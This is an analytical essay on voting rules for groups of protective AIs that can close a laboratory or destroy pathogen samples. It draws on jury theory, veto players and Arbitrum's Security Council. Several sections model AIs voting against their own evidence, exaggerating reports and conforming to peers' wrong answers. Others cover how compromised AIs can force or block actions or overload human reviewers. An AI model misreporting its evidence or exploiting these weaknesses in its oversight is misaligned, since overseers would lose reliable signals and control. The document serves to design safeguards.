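A veto is most valuable when the proposed action could be catastrophic and the default is fairly safe. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular account, three officers had to agree before the crew could fire it, and two were in favour but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

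If that is what happened, one dissenter may have prevented a nuclear war. The vote would have been two to one for firing, so a majority rule would have led to an attack. Not firing meant only that the submarine had to surface in front of its enemies.

The evidence that Arkhipov vetoed a launch is limited. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, calmed down and decided to surface. In that account, the captain changed his own mind, perhaps because of Arkhipov's advice, and nobody formally vetoed the launch. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain gave the order. The requirement to consult may have mattered more than the power to refuse, because it gave the angry captain time to think. Protective AIs would not get angry, but a second look at the evidence could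 also catch their errors.

Tsebelis offers a less dramatic case of vetoes preserving a good situation. Switzerland has many veto players and low inflation. He argued that vetoes preserve whatever a country already has, so a country that starts with low inflation tends to keep it. Some economists had expected countries with many veto players to have high inflation and large deficits, because each player would resist cuts to its own share of spending. Swiss habits and institutions unrelated to vetoes could also explain the low inflation.

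### Too few vetoes and too many

MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, compared the governments of Thailand, the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia during the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98, when all four currencies came under pressure within months. He argued that investors fear two opposite failings. A government with many veto players may be unable to change a harmful policy (rigidity), while one with very few can change policy so easily that nobody trusts its promises (volatility). The risk to investors should therefore follow a U-shaped curve, lowest at an intermediate number of veto players.

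| Country | Veto players | Policy problem | Fall in investment, 1996–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | one, the president | severe volatility | extreme |
| Malaysia | one, the ruling party's leadership | volatility | severe |
| Philippines | three, the president and two chambers | neither extreme | mildest, but still large |
| Thailand | at least six coalition parties | severe rigidity | severe |

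Thailand shows how a recognised threat can fail to break a deadlock. Its economy was clearly in trouble by late 1996, and a new government took office promising tough measures. The finance minister, Amnuay Virawan, won cabinet approval for a first round of spending cuts, but these threatened projects that coalition parties valued, and opposition hardened when he asked for more. The government also failed to deal with the country's weak finance companies before the currency collapsed in July 1997. The parties had few ideological differences and were fighting over who would bear the losses, much like the AI that holds out for 0.9 in the earlier example.

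MacIntyre wrote that four cases could not strongly demonstrate anything. It is also easy to fit a U-shaped curve to four points. His main defence is that the countries' starting positions do not explain the results. The Philippines had the highest public debt and the lowest credit rating of the four in 1996, yet it suffered least. A rival explanation is that Thailand and Indonesia owed more in short-term debt than they held in foreign reserves, while the Philippines did not. This does not explain Malaysia, which had no such shortfall and still suffered badly. The number of veto players does not explain the difference between Malaysia and Indonesia, which had one each. MacIntyre distinguishes them by pointing out that a party could restrain Malaysia's leader, while nobody could restrain Indonesia's president.

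Volatility is still a danger, and false-alarm and missed-threat rates don't measure it because they are calculated as if each decision were final. In MacIntyre's cases, it came from leaders who could change course at will. A group of protective AIs could instead become volatile if its threshold were so low that rival members could keep reversing each other's decisions. Suppose five AIs set the permitted level of virus research, their ideal levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and raising the level takes the same number of votes as lowering it.

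| Votes needed (k) | Levels that nobody can change | Levels that rivals can push either way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 2 | none | between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.7 | none |
| 5 | 0.1 to 0.9 | none |

With a threshold of two, the AIs at 0.1 and 0.3 could lower the level from 0.5, and those at 0.7 and 0.9 could then raise it again. With a threshold of four, the group could correct a level of 0.8 but not one of 0.6. A majority avoids both problems here because the members disagree along a single dimension. When a policy has two dimensions, a majority can almost always find an alternative it prefers to the status quo, as Tsebelis notes, so even majority rule can cycle repeatedly through the same policies.

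The laboratory's closure could become such a dispute. One AI might most want the laboratory closed, with inspection as its second choice and leaving it open as its last. A second might prefer inspection, then leaving it open, then closure. A third might prefer leaving it open, then closure, then inspection. Two of the three would then vote for inspection over leaving it open, two for closure over inspection, and two for leaving it open over closure. The group could go from open to inspection to closure and back to open, with a majority in favour of every step.

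## Members that vote strategically or are compromised

In the dispute over closing or inspecting the laboratory, each AI voted for the option it preferred. The binomial error rates rest on a similar assumption, that each AI votes for a shutdown exactly when its own evidence points to a release. But an AI that cares about the group's decision may have reason to vote against its own evidence, even if all five want the same outcome. Economists call this strategic voting. An attacker might also gain control of an AI, and its vote would then not depend on the evidence.

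### A vote that counts only when everyone else agrees

Suppose closing the laboratory takes all five votes, and one AI has found no sign of a release. Its vote matters only if the other four vote for closure, so it can decide how to vote by assuming that they have. If they followed their evidence, with d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, their votes multiply the odds of a release by 9⁴, or 6,561. Its own evidence divides the odds by 9, which leaves them 729 times as high as at the start. With β = 1, the AI should vote to close the laboratory even though it has seen nothing wrong.

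*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) builds a model of juries around this reasoning. Each juror receives a private signal of guilt or innocence, all signals are equally reliable, and all jurors accept the same risk of convicting an innocent person. If they all ignored their signals, the other votes would carry no information, and each juror would do better to follow their own signal. In the model's equilibrium, jurors with a guilty signal always vote to convict, jurors with an innocent signal vote to convict with some probability σ, and no juror can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

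For the five AIs, σ has to make an AI with reassuring evidence indifferent between its two votes:

(1/9) × (γ₁/γ₀)⁴ = β.

The probability that an AI votes for closure is γ₁ = 0.9 + 0.1σ when there is a release and γ₀ = 0.1 + 0.9σ when there is none. With β = 1, the probability σ that an AI votes for closure when it has seen nothing wrong is about 0.5. The group's false-alarm rate is γ₀⁵ and its missed-threat rate is 1 − γ₁⁵.

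| Rule and behaviour | False alarms | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, each AI follows its evidence | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Unanimity, each AI follows its evidence | 0.001% | 41% |
| Unanimity, each AI votes strategically | 5.0% | 23% |

Unanimity now produces nearly six times as many false alarms as majority rule, and far more misses. Under majority rule, the AIs have no reason to vote strategically when β is 1, because a vote changes the result only if the other four split two to two, and those four votes cancel out as evidence.

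Enlarging the group makes unanimity worse. In the same model, the false-alarm rate is 2.9% with three AIs, 5.0% with five and 7.0% with twelve. For signals that are right with probability p, it approaches

[βp/(1 − p)]^(−p/(2p − 1)),

which is 8.4% here, whereas the majority's error rate falls to zero.

Judged by how the AIs themselves weigh the two errors, strategic voting works better than honest voting would. With β = 1, the two error rates under unanimity add up to 28% if the AIs vote strategically and 41% if they vote honestly. Strategic voting helps because it partly offsets a threshold that is too high for that weighting. If β is above 729, unanimity is the best threshold for these five AIs. An AI with reassuring evidence should then vote against closure even when the other four have voted for it, so it no longer has an incentive to vote strategically.

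The danger arises when designers and AIs weigh false alarms and misses differently. Suppose releases are as common as innocent cases, and the designers require unanimity because they consider a false alarm 999 times as bad as a miss. They would expect one false alarm in 100,000 innocent cases, but they would get one in 20 if the AIs consider both errors equally bad and vote strategically.

The same reasoning can also make an AI less willing to vote for an alarm. At k = 1, an AI with alarming evidence knows that its vote matters only if the other four have seen nothing alarming, which is a reason to doubt its own evidence. Bostrom and colleagues recommended this correction for the unilateralist's curse.

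Strategic voting is less justified when the AIs share errors, because the other four votes are then much weaker evidence than they seem. An AI that overlooked this would override its own evidence far too readily.

### Second reviews and straw polls

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added two features of real trials to the model and found conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium. The first feature is the mistrial. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury acquits unless it votes unanimously to convict. But under the American federal rule that Povilonis (2026) quotes, a judge may declare a mistrial if the jury cannot agree, and the government may then retry the defendant.

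The equivalent for the five AIs would be to require unanimity both to close the laboratory and to clear it, with a new review on fresh evidence after any split. An AI's vote would then matter only when the other four agree, whether for or against closure. An AI with reassuring evidence expects the others to have reassuring evidence too, so if it voted for closure, it would most likely just cause another review. If all five vote honestly and independently, each review ends in agreement 59% of the time, and the final decision is wrong about once in 59,000 cases. A single majority vote would be wrong about 500 times as often.

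This is slower, taking an average of 1.7 reviews instead of one. Each further review also needs evidence the AIs have not already seen, because AIs that reviewed the same file again would mostly repeat their votes, as Li and Hai's models did.

Coughlan also adds a straw poll, in which jurors say what they think before they vote. If the five AIs all report their evidence honestly and β is 1, they will agree that closure is justified when at least three of the five reports are alarming. They will then all vote the same way, so unanimity gives the same 0.86% error rates as a majority. Coughlan concluded that unanimous verdicts outperform every other rule when jurors vote honestly in this way. His result requires jurors to have similar enough standards of proof, because a juror with a very different standard would gain by misreporting the evidence.

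Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, proved that when a group can talk before voting, every threshold k from 2 to n − 1 allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The members can use their discussion to settle on an option and then all vote for it. No single vote can change a unanimous result at these thresholds, so no member gains by voting differently. The thresholds 1 and n allow at most the same outcomes and sometimes fewer, because a single member can still overturn the group's decision.

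In one example, four jurors each have evidence that is right three quarters of the time. Two would convict if the probability of guilt were above 40%, and the other two, including the fourth juror, only if it were above 60%. One possible policy is to convict when at least two of the first three jurors have evidence of guilt. Without discussion, the jurors can follow this policy if conviction takes two votes and the fourth juror always votes to acquit. If conviction takes three votes, they cannot follow it, because the fourth juror would always have to vote to convict despite having the stricter standard. With discussion, they can follow it under either rule. If at least two of the first three report evidence of guilt, the probability of guilt is at least 64% even when the fourth juror's own evidence suggests innocence, so the fourth juror is willing to convict.

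The theorem shows what a group could do, which may differ from what it will do. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out in *Deliberation and Voting Rules* that the proof depends on everyone expecting a unanimous vote. With that expectation, members may also all vote for an option that most of them dislike, because each thinks its own vote cannot matter. Gerardi and Yariv rule out such votes under some conditions, but only for members whom others' evidence could persuade. They describe a jury in which nine members want acquittal and three want conviction, whatever the evidence. If nobody votes against their own preference, the jury convicts when three votes are enough and acquits when it needs four. Discussion does not change either result. AIs with instructions from rival states could form a similar group.

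Small differences in aims can also make a discussion less honest. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that, under a unanimity rule, debate can be fully honest only if all members have identical preferences and know that they do. An AI slightly keener on closure than the rest can exaggerate its evidence without risk, because it can still veto closure if the other reports are reassuring. Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, quotes Feddersen's remark that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than people had thought. Larger groups may do no better. Odora proves in *Deliberation and Voting* that, when voters' interests partly conflict and there are enough voters, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule.

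Members may also differ in how they read the evidence, which is less harmful. In *Is Diversity (Un)Biased?*, Oraiopoulos and Kavadias modelled company committees that decide whether to continue risky projects, such as drug trials. When strategic members value a project differently, the committee approves more bad projects and rejects more good ones, and more reliable information makes this worse. When members instead give different weight to their own information, the committee can become less likely to make whichever error is costlier. Designers could therefore welcome AIs that interpret genetic sequences differently, while requiring them all to agree on how harmful a mistaken shutdown would be.

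### Experiments with small juries

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory on people in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Groups of three or six made jury-like decisions, and each member had some private information about the right answer. The experiment compared majority rule with unanimity, and groups that held a straw poll with groups that did not. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted.

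Contrary to the prediction, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule. A unanimous verdict needs every vote, so its error rate depends heavily on how often members override their evidence. If the five AIs did so 30% of the time instead of 50%, the false-alarm rate under unanimity would fall from 5.0% to 0.7%, slightly below the 0.86% under majority rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer may therefore be wrong about which rule convicts more innocent people even if they are right about how jurors reason.

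Other experiments suggest that strategic voting does not depend on special laboratory conditions. In Li and Suzuki's *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (2015), people voted strategically even without explicit probabilities for how their information related to the truth. Having members vote one after another may not prevent strategic voting. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* cites a proof by Dekel and Piccione that sequential voting can have the same equilibrium as simultaneous voting, including the wrongful convictions.

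Gerardi and Yariv report that participants in the straw polls tended to reveal their information, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicts. They also describe an experiment by Blinder and Morgan in which groups that could talk took about as long to decide under unanimity as under majority rule. Discussion may therefore remove much of the delay of waiting for a last independent vote, at least among people who want the same answer.

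### AIs that share a goal

Protective AIs might fit the assumption of strategic reasoning better than people do. Software can easily work out when a vote matters, and AIs built by similar methods may predict each other well. Whether they use these abilities to vote strategically depends on how their developers train them. An AI rewarded for the group's decision has a reason to do so, but one rewarded for the accuracy of its own vote does not, because a vote against its own evidence would usually count as a mistake.

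If the AIs share a goal and can exchange evidence, they have little need to vote strategically, since they can pool their evidence and vote together. But k then no longer determines how much evidence a shutdown requires. With β = 1, five such AIs will all vote for shutdown on three alarming reports, whether the rule requires three, four or five votes. Designers who want stronger evidence before a shutdown would have to train the AIs to give more weight to false alarms, or make the rule count separate findings instead of votes.

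AIs may also follow each other for worse reasons. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, had language models solve reasoning problems after seeing other agents' answers, and the models often conformed to wrong ones. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate sometimes reduced models' accuracy, because they abandoned correct answers in response to a peer's flawed reasoning. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and the test problems had little in common with a catastrophe. The results are still a good reason to test whether exchanging views improves a group's decisions before relying on it.

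Conformity can weaken a vote even when each AI has good reason to conform. Suppose five AIs vote one after another, and each sees the earlier votes. Each follows its own evidence until one side leads by two votes, then joins that side because a two-vote lead is stronger evidence than its own finding. Under majority rule, each error rate rises from 0.86% to 1.5%. Under unanimity, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.001% to 1%, because the other three AIs join whenever the first two mistakenly vote for closure. A unanimous vote for closure then multiplies the odds of a release by 81 instead of 59,049. Designers can avoid this by having each AI record a sealed vote before it sees the others' votes. The AIs could then share evidence and vote again, and the size of the shift between the two votes would show how much they had influenced each other.

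### Forcing an action and blocking one

Pooled evidence and sealed votes help honest members, but an attacker who controls some of the AIs will ignore the evidence. The attacker needs k AIs to force a shutdown, or n − k + 1 to block one by voting against it. Raising k by one means the attacker needs one more AI to force a shutdown and one fewer to block one.

| Votes needed (k) | Members needed to force a shutdown | Members needed to block one | False alarms if one of the five always votes to act | Missed threats if one of the five always refuses |
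|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 100% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 34% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.37% | 34% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |

In a *k*-of-*n* vote, *k* corrupted members can force a false alarm, and *n* − *k* + 1 can block a real one. Requiring a majority makes the smaller of these two numbers as large as possible. To withstand *a* corrupted members in both directions, a group needs both numbers to be greater than *a*, and therefore needs at least 2*a* + 1 members. Adding a fourth AI to a group of three doesn't help, because one of the numbers stays at two, but a fifth raises both to three. Byzantine fault tolerance, the computing theory of agreement among faulty members, sets a stricter requirement when a corrupted member can tell different members different things.

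A corrupted AI that cannot decide the vote alone can still change the outcome. The error rates in the table assume that the four honest members have d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and err independently. Under majority rule, if one AI always votes to act, two mistaken votes from honest members are enough to cause a false alarm, which raises the false alarm rate from 0.86% to 5.2%. The group also misses fewer releases, 0.37% instead of 0.86%. An AI that always refuses reverses these effects. If an attacker controls two of the five members and both always vote to act, one honest member's mistake is enough to close the laboratory, which happens in 27% of innocent cases.

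A corrupted vote is more useful to an attacker when the honest members tend to make the same errors. With a latent correlation of 0.6 between the honest members, an AI that always votes to act raises the false-alarm rate under majority rule from 6.5% to about 10%, which is no better than the rate for one honest AI deciding alone. An attacker who could choose when to use the vote would gain more by waiting for a case the honest members were likely to misjudge.

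The attackers' goals determine whether designers should worry more about a corrupted AI forcing a protective action or blocking one. Someone who plans a release wants to block a shutdown, and needs the corrupted AI only on the day of the release. Someone who wants to hurt the laboratory's country could do so by forcing the protective action on any day. The more destructive the action, the stronger the case for making it hard to force. Requiring a unanimous vote makes the action hardest to force, but lets one corrupted AI block every shutdown.

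Exchanging evidence gives a corrupted AI influence beyond its vote. Take a four-of-five rule with β = 1. If the AIs vote separately, one corrupted AI can raise false alarms only to 0.37% by always voting to act, but it can raise misses to 34% by always refusing. If the AIs pool their reports first and the honest ones believe them, every honest AI will vote for closure whenever at least three of the five reports are alarming. The corrupted AI can then raise false alarms to 5.2% by always reporting alarming evidence, or misses to 5.2% by always reporting reassuring evidence. Pooling therefore removes most of the protection against a forced shutdown that came from requiring a fourth vote, but makes the group much harder to block. Honest members could limit the damage by sharing raw evidence that the others can check, such as virus samples, and ignoring conclusions offered without evidence.

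The number of members also overstates security when one party can control several of them. If the same company built three of the five AIs, anyone who controls its software updates could force or block a shutdown under majority rule. Choosing AIs from different developers would reduce this risk, even if it did little to reduce shared errors.

### When more guards mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to nuclear sites can make them less secure, because each extra guard is also an insider who may help a thief. If each guard has a 2% chance of being disloyal and any one of them could let a thief in, the risk is 2% with one guard, 9.6% with five and 18% with ten. Two of Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards assassinated her in 1984, and more bodyguards of the same kind would not necessarily have made her safer.

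A voting threshold is a good answer to Sagan's argument when the vote actually controls the action. If each of the five AIs has a 2% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least three are corrupt is only about 0.008%. But the chance that at least one is corrupt is 9.6%, and Sagan's argument applies fully where one corrupt member can force a shutdown (k = 1) or block one (unanimity). Independence matters as much here as it does for honest errors. If a tenth of each AI's risk comes from a cause that would corrupt all five together, such as tampering with shared training data, the chance of a corrupt majority rises to about 0.2%. A threshold also does not protect secrets. If all five AIs hold the details of a pathogen, any corrupt member can leak them, and each new member adds to that risk.

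Sagan also warned that guards may become careless if they expect someone else to catch what they miss. Training could create the same problem in AIs by teaching each one to spend little effort on cases that the other four usually get right. If five AIs are each wrong 25% of the time, their majority is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than one careful AI with a 10% error rate. Carelessness is easier to fix in AIs than in guards because developers can score each AI on its own sealed vote. They can also run the same simulated release with and without the other members to see whether an AI's detection rate falls when the others are present.

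Sagan also argues that people who feel protected may take greater risks. This part of his argument is harder to answer, because those people would be the designers and governments. A majority vote of five independent AIs produces about a twelfth as many false alarms as one AI, so a government might conclude that it can safely give the group power over an action twelve times as destructive. But if the AIs' errors have a latent correlation of 0.6, the group's false-alarm rate is 6.5% rather than 0.86%, and the expected harm from false alarms would be nearly eight times that of a single AI with power over the milder action.

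## Different thresholds for different actions and stages

A government that lets the group take a more destructive action can require more votes for it. The best threshold k depends on the weighted odds β, which differ between actions. Closing the laboratory by mistake does less harm than destroying everything in it by mistake, so closing it can require fewer votes.

Under a two-stage rule, two of the five AIs could close the laboratory, which people can reopen later, but destroying its virus samples, which nobody can undo, would take four votes. With d = 0.9, f = 0.1 and independent votes, the group closes the laboratory in 8.1% of cases without a release and fails to close it in 0.046% of real releases. It destroys the samples in 0.046% of cases without a release and fails to destroy them in 8.1% of real releases. In nearly all of those failures, the group still closes the laboratory.

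Closing the laboratory first also changes the second decision. Inaction could lead to an epidemic while the laboratory is open, but once it is closed, the main risk of leaving the samples intact is that someone removes them later. A miss at the second stage is therefore less harmful, which raises β and justifies a higher threshold.

Some made-up costs show how much the designers could gain. Let a mistaken closure cost 1, the mistaken destruction of samples a further 100, a release that the group never contains 1,000, and a release that it contains without destroying the samples 20. Over a thousand cases, a hundred of them real releases, the losses are:

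| Rule | Loss from mistaken actions | Loss from missed threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes for both steps together | 7,405 | 46 | 7,451 |
| Three votes for both steps together | 778 | 856 | 1,634 |
| Four votes for both steps together | 42 | 8,146 | 8,188 |
| Two votes to close, four to destroy | 115 | 208 | 323 |

The two-stage rule loses about a fifth as much as the best single threshold.

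### New evidence for the second vote

The figures above come from one ballot, and the group compares its result with two thresholds. A second ballot on the same file would add almost nothing, since the AIs would mostly repeat their votes.

Closure helps because it gives inspectors time to gather new evidence by testing the drains and reading the access records. If this evidence is as good as the first batch and its errors are independent, the designers could lower the second threshold to three. The group would then destroy an innocent laboratory's samples in 0.07% of cases and wrongly leave samples intact in 0.9% of releases, compared with 0.046% and 8.1% from a single ballot. Requiring six of the ten votes from both rounds combined works better still, with error rates of 0.014% and 0.19%. None of this holds if the inspectors send their samples to the same faulty sequencing service. Closure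 can also alert a guilty operator, who may destroy the records before anyone reads them.

Repeated closures can do lasting harm even if each one is reversible. If the AIs examined a thousand innocent scares a year and each mistaken closure lasted two weeks, about three laboratories would be shut at any time. If they reviewed one innocent laboratory every week, it would stay open for about 12 weeks on average between closures and lose a seventh of its working time. After a few years, it might have no staff left to reopen it. One corrupted AI that always voted to act would roughly quadruple the number of mistaken closures.

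The designers could require a third vote to close a laboratory that the group had recently closed by mistake. But someone planning a release could exploit that rule by provoking a false alarm first.

### The Arbitrum Security Council

Arbitrum is a network for trading digital assets that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain. Its token holders govern it by voting through an organisation called the Arbitrum DAO, and they elect a twelve-member Security Council that can change the network's software. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of the twelve members to approve any council action, emergency or not. Emergency actions take effect at once, while ordinary ones go through an eight-day wait, a period for challenges and a final three-day wait, so that users who object can withdraw their money. The council may skip the delay only in "a true security emergency", and must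 publish a report afterwards.

Arbitrum's council used to have two thresholds. Nine members could change the software immediately, while seven could do so after a delay. Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024) explains why the token holders raised the lower threshold. The nine-vote group was supposed to stop malicious changes by the seven-vote group, but both groups were drawn from the same twelve people. If seven agreed on a bad change, only five remained to oppose it, so the network was only as secure as a seven-of-twelve vote. The proposal also offered the option of a longer delay, but voters chose the higher threshold.

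The two-stage rule for the laboratory avoids this weakness as long as the two AIs that can close it have no way to destroy the samples.

With nine votes required, any four members can block an action. The constitution also says that no organisation should have more than three people on the council, so that none can block a vote alone.

A lower threshold would probably have saved the council less than an hour on each of these two emergency fixes. On 13 October 2025 it fixed a software fault about two hours after first hearing of it. According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), eleven of the twelve members were available, and the signed change took effect 42 minutes after they received it. Another fix, in May 2026, took nearly three days, but the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) reports that the change was executed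 40 minutes after it was finished. Preparing and reviewing it took the rest of the time.

The council's most disputed action resembled the closure of a laboratory. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that runs partly on Arbitrum. The theft happened during a weekend (The Block, *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*, 2026), and the council froze about a quarter of the money on the Monday night. (The council's post dates the freeze to 21 April, but The Block had already reported it in the first half-hour of that day.) According to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed a contract on Ethereum so that it could move funds in the thieves' name, sent the funds to an address where nobody could spend them, and restored the contract. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance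 could release the funds.

This was a two-stage rule in practice. The first stage worked, but a legal restriction complicated the second. The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026) reports that 90.96% of the votes favoured releasing the money to a fund for repairing the damage, but that a court had already restricted the DAO from moving it. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, had notified the DAO on behalf of people with court judgments against North Korea, who claimed the money. The freeze was technically reversible, but it had put the money within reach of claimants who had played no part in the original emergency. Lawsuits or a diplomatic dispute could likewise keep a closed laboratory from reopening after the AIs had cleared it.

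### Closures that lapse

If reopening needs a decision, a mistaken closure can outlast the fear that caused it. A closure could instead end automatically unless enough members renew it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman (2004) proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless the legislature renewed them by a larger majority each time. Expiry dates alone may achieve little. France declared a 12-day state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and renewals kept it in force until 2017.

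For the five AIs, the rule might require two votes for the first week of closure and one more for each further week. The table compares the results if the AIs keep their first votes with the results if they vote each week on fresh, independent evidence of the same quality.

| Week | Votes needed | Innocent laboratory closed, votes unchanged | Real release contained, votes unchanged | Real release contained, fresh votes |
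|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.86% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.046% | 91.9% | 91.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.001% | 59% | 54% |

The first renewal ends about nine in ten mistaken closures and very few justified ones. But by the fourth week, the rule would reopen the laboratory in almost half of real releases. Fresh votes make this slightly worse, because every vote has to renew the closure for it to continue.

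A longer closure does more harm, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But for members this accurate, β has to rise at least 6,561-fold before the best threshold moves from two votes to five. Fear of error could justify one extra vote, perhaps two. Ackerman worried instead that those in power would misuse an emergency, and a rising threshold makes more sense against that danger. By the last stage, every member has a veto, which protects a state whose rivals would like to keep its laboratory closed permanently.

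A successful closure may also remove the evidence for renewing it. If infections stop because the laboratory is shut, the next week's hospital reports will look reassuring. The members would need evidence about the laboratory itself as well as the epidemic.

Tribe replied to Ackerman in *The anti-emergency Constitution*, objecting to the very idea of gaps in a constitution during which those in power act to save the nation. An expiry date answers only part of that objection, because it limits how long a power lasts but not what its holders do with it. If the AIs could destroy the laboratory's samples in the first week, reopening the laboratory in the second would not restore them.

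### Silence as consent

A different arrangement lets a proposed action go ahead unless enough members object within a set time. Silence then counts as support.

Take the AIs from the discussion of waiting times, each of which needs an hour on average to respond, and give them two hours to decide on a proposed closure. Four votes in favour and fewer than two objections would be the same requirement without a deadline. With one, they differ greatly:

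| Rule with a two-hour limit | False alarms | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Needs four votes in favour | 0.03% | 31% |
| Goes ahead unless two members object | 1.0% | 6.3% |

The objection rule is better here if β is below about 25. It suits fast threats and mild actions because it keeps slow members from blocking a response.

Counting silence as consent is also easy to abuse. An attacker who cannot corrupt any of the AIs could disconnect four of the five and then propose a closure, which the fifth could not stop alone. The designers could count silence as consent only from members that had confirmed receiving the proposal. They would still have to make sure that members examined it, since an AI that expects others to object has little reason to look closely.

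Arbitrum has a window of this kind, though using it is very demanding. The flaw that the council fixed in May 2026 would have let anyone send a message that stopped the DAO from carrying out major decisions. The message would have waited in a queue for seven days, during which the council could have cancelled it, but only if somebody noticed it and nine members acted.

### Starting and stopping

Many people would accept a high threshold for starting a dangerous action if a few members could stop it. Under Weitzman's rule for cooling the planet, for example, increasing the cooling takes three quarters of the votes and reducing it takes one quarter.

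If k of n members can start an action, stopping it must take at least n − k + 1 votes. Up to n − k members may oppose the action when it starts, and if that many votes could stop it, the opponents could cancel it at once, so the action would really need more than k supporters. In a group of five, an action that takes four votes to start must therefore take at least two to stop. If two AIs can close a laboratory, reopening it must take four votes, because if three were enough, the other three AIs could overrule the two immediately and closure would really require three votes. A group of five cannot make an action easy both to start and to stop, except by letting it lapse.

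The designers could also give the power to stop an action to a separate body. ENS, a naming system for Ethereum addresses that its token holders govern, has a security council that can block harmful proposals but cannot propose or amend anything itself, and its authority is time-limited. ENS's guidelines suggest that four of the eight members should be enough to act, on the grounds that a higher threshold makes coordination harder, while a lower one exposes the organisation if a few signers are compromised. Four corrupt members could block good proposals but, without the power to propose, could not launch bad ones.

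Stopping an action is often unsafe, so requiring only a few votes to stop it can be dangerous. If a cooling scheme had masked decades of warming, ending it suddenly would bring much of that warming back within years. If the AIs had split a computer network to isolate a self-copying program, calling off the operation halfway could reconnect infected machines to clean ones. An attacker who wanted to cause such damage would need only the few votes required to stop the action. For operations like these, the designers should define a safe state in advance and let the same small number of votes trigger a return to it. If no such state exists, stopping should require as many votes as starting.

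### Sending split votes to people

People could decide the cases on which the AIs are closely split. The group would act if four or five AIs voted for closure, take no action if one or none did, and refer the case to officials if two or three did. The AIs would then make each kind of error without human review in 0.046% of cases, and officials would see about 8.1% of cases.

This beats a majority vote only if the officials are right more often than the majority in the hardest cases, where the AIs split. If the AIs' errors are independent, the majority is right in 90% of split votes, and the overall error rate is 0.86%. Officials who are right in 80% of split votes would raise that rate to about 1.7%, while officials who are right in 95% would halve it. If the AIs share errors, as current models do, the officials can be less accurate and still beat the majority. With a latent correlation of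 0.6, the majority is right in only about two thirds of split votes.

Shared errors can also make the AIs agree, and under the rule they act without consulting anyone when nearly all of them agree. At that correlation, they would close the laboratory this way in 3% of innocent cases. Officials would have to examine some of the near-unanimous votes as well, at least before an irreversible step.

A corrupted AI could also overload the officials by always voting to act. This would raise the share of innocent cases they had to review from 8.1% to 34%, and tired reviewers tend to approve whatever they are given. Closing the laboratory at two votes, as under the two-stage rule, would give the officials more time but cause more mistaken closures.

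### Who classifies the action

Separate thresholds give a lot of power to whoever decides which threshold applies. Two AIs might propose cutting a laboratory's electricity and call it containment, even though the freezers would warm up and the samples would be ruined within days. If two votes were enough to classify the power cut as reversible, those two AIs could destroy the samples without meeting the higher threshold for irreversible actions.

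The designers could agree beforehand on a list of how many votes each action needs. Locking the laboratory's doors would take two votes, and any action on its power supply would take four. Measures not on the list would also need four, so the group would miss many more threats in an unfamiliar emergency. The list is still better than requiring four votes to classify an action as reversible, because two AIs that wanted the laboratory open could then block any closure by disputing its category, which would in effect raise the threshold for containment to four.

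Arbitrum has had both kinds of difficulty. Every ordinary proposal is labelled as constitutional or non-constitutional, which affects how many votes it needs and how long it must wait. The constitution includes non-binding advice that members vote against a wrongly labelled proposal. For emergency actions, the nine members who approve a change also judge whether there is an emergency.

That judgement has covered a wider range of cases over time. The constitution gives a critical vulnerability in one of the DAO's networks as its example of an emergency. The Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action Transparency Report* (2024) describes a clear case, in which two faults could have stopped ordinary users from making transactions. Freezing the money stolen from Kelp DAO was a less clear case. Most of those who replied to the council's announcement approved of the freeze,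 but several asked for published criteria, and one pointed out that the same technique could be used to impersonate any user. The council froze assets again on 30 October 2026, after a theft from the exchange Binance. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* describes a vote on returning them, due to end on 4 December, and a court injunction that could delay the return.

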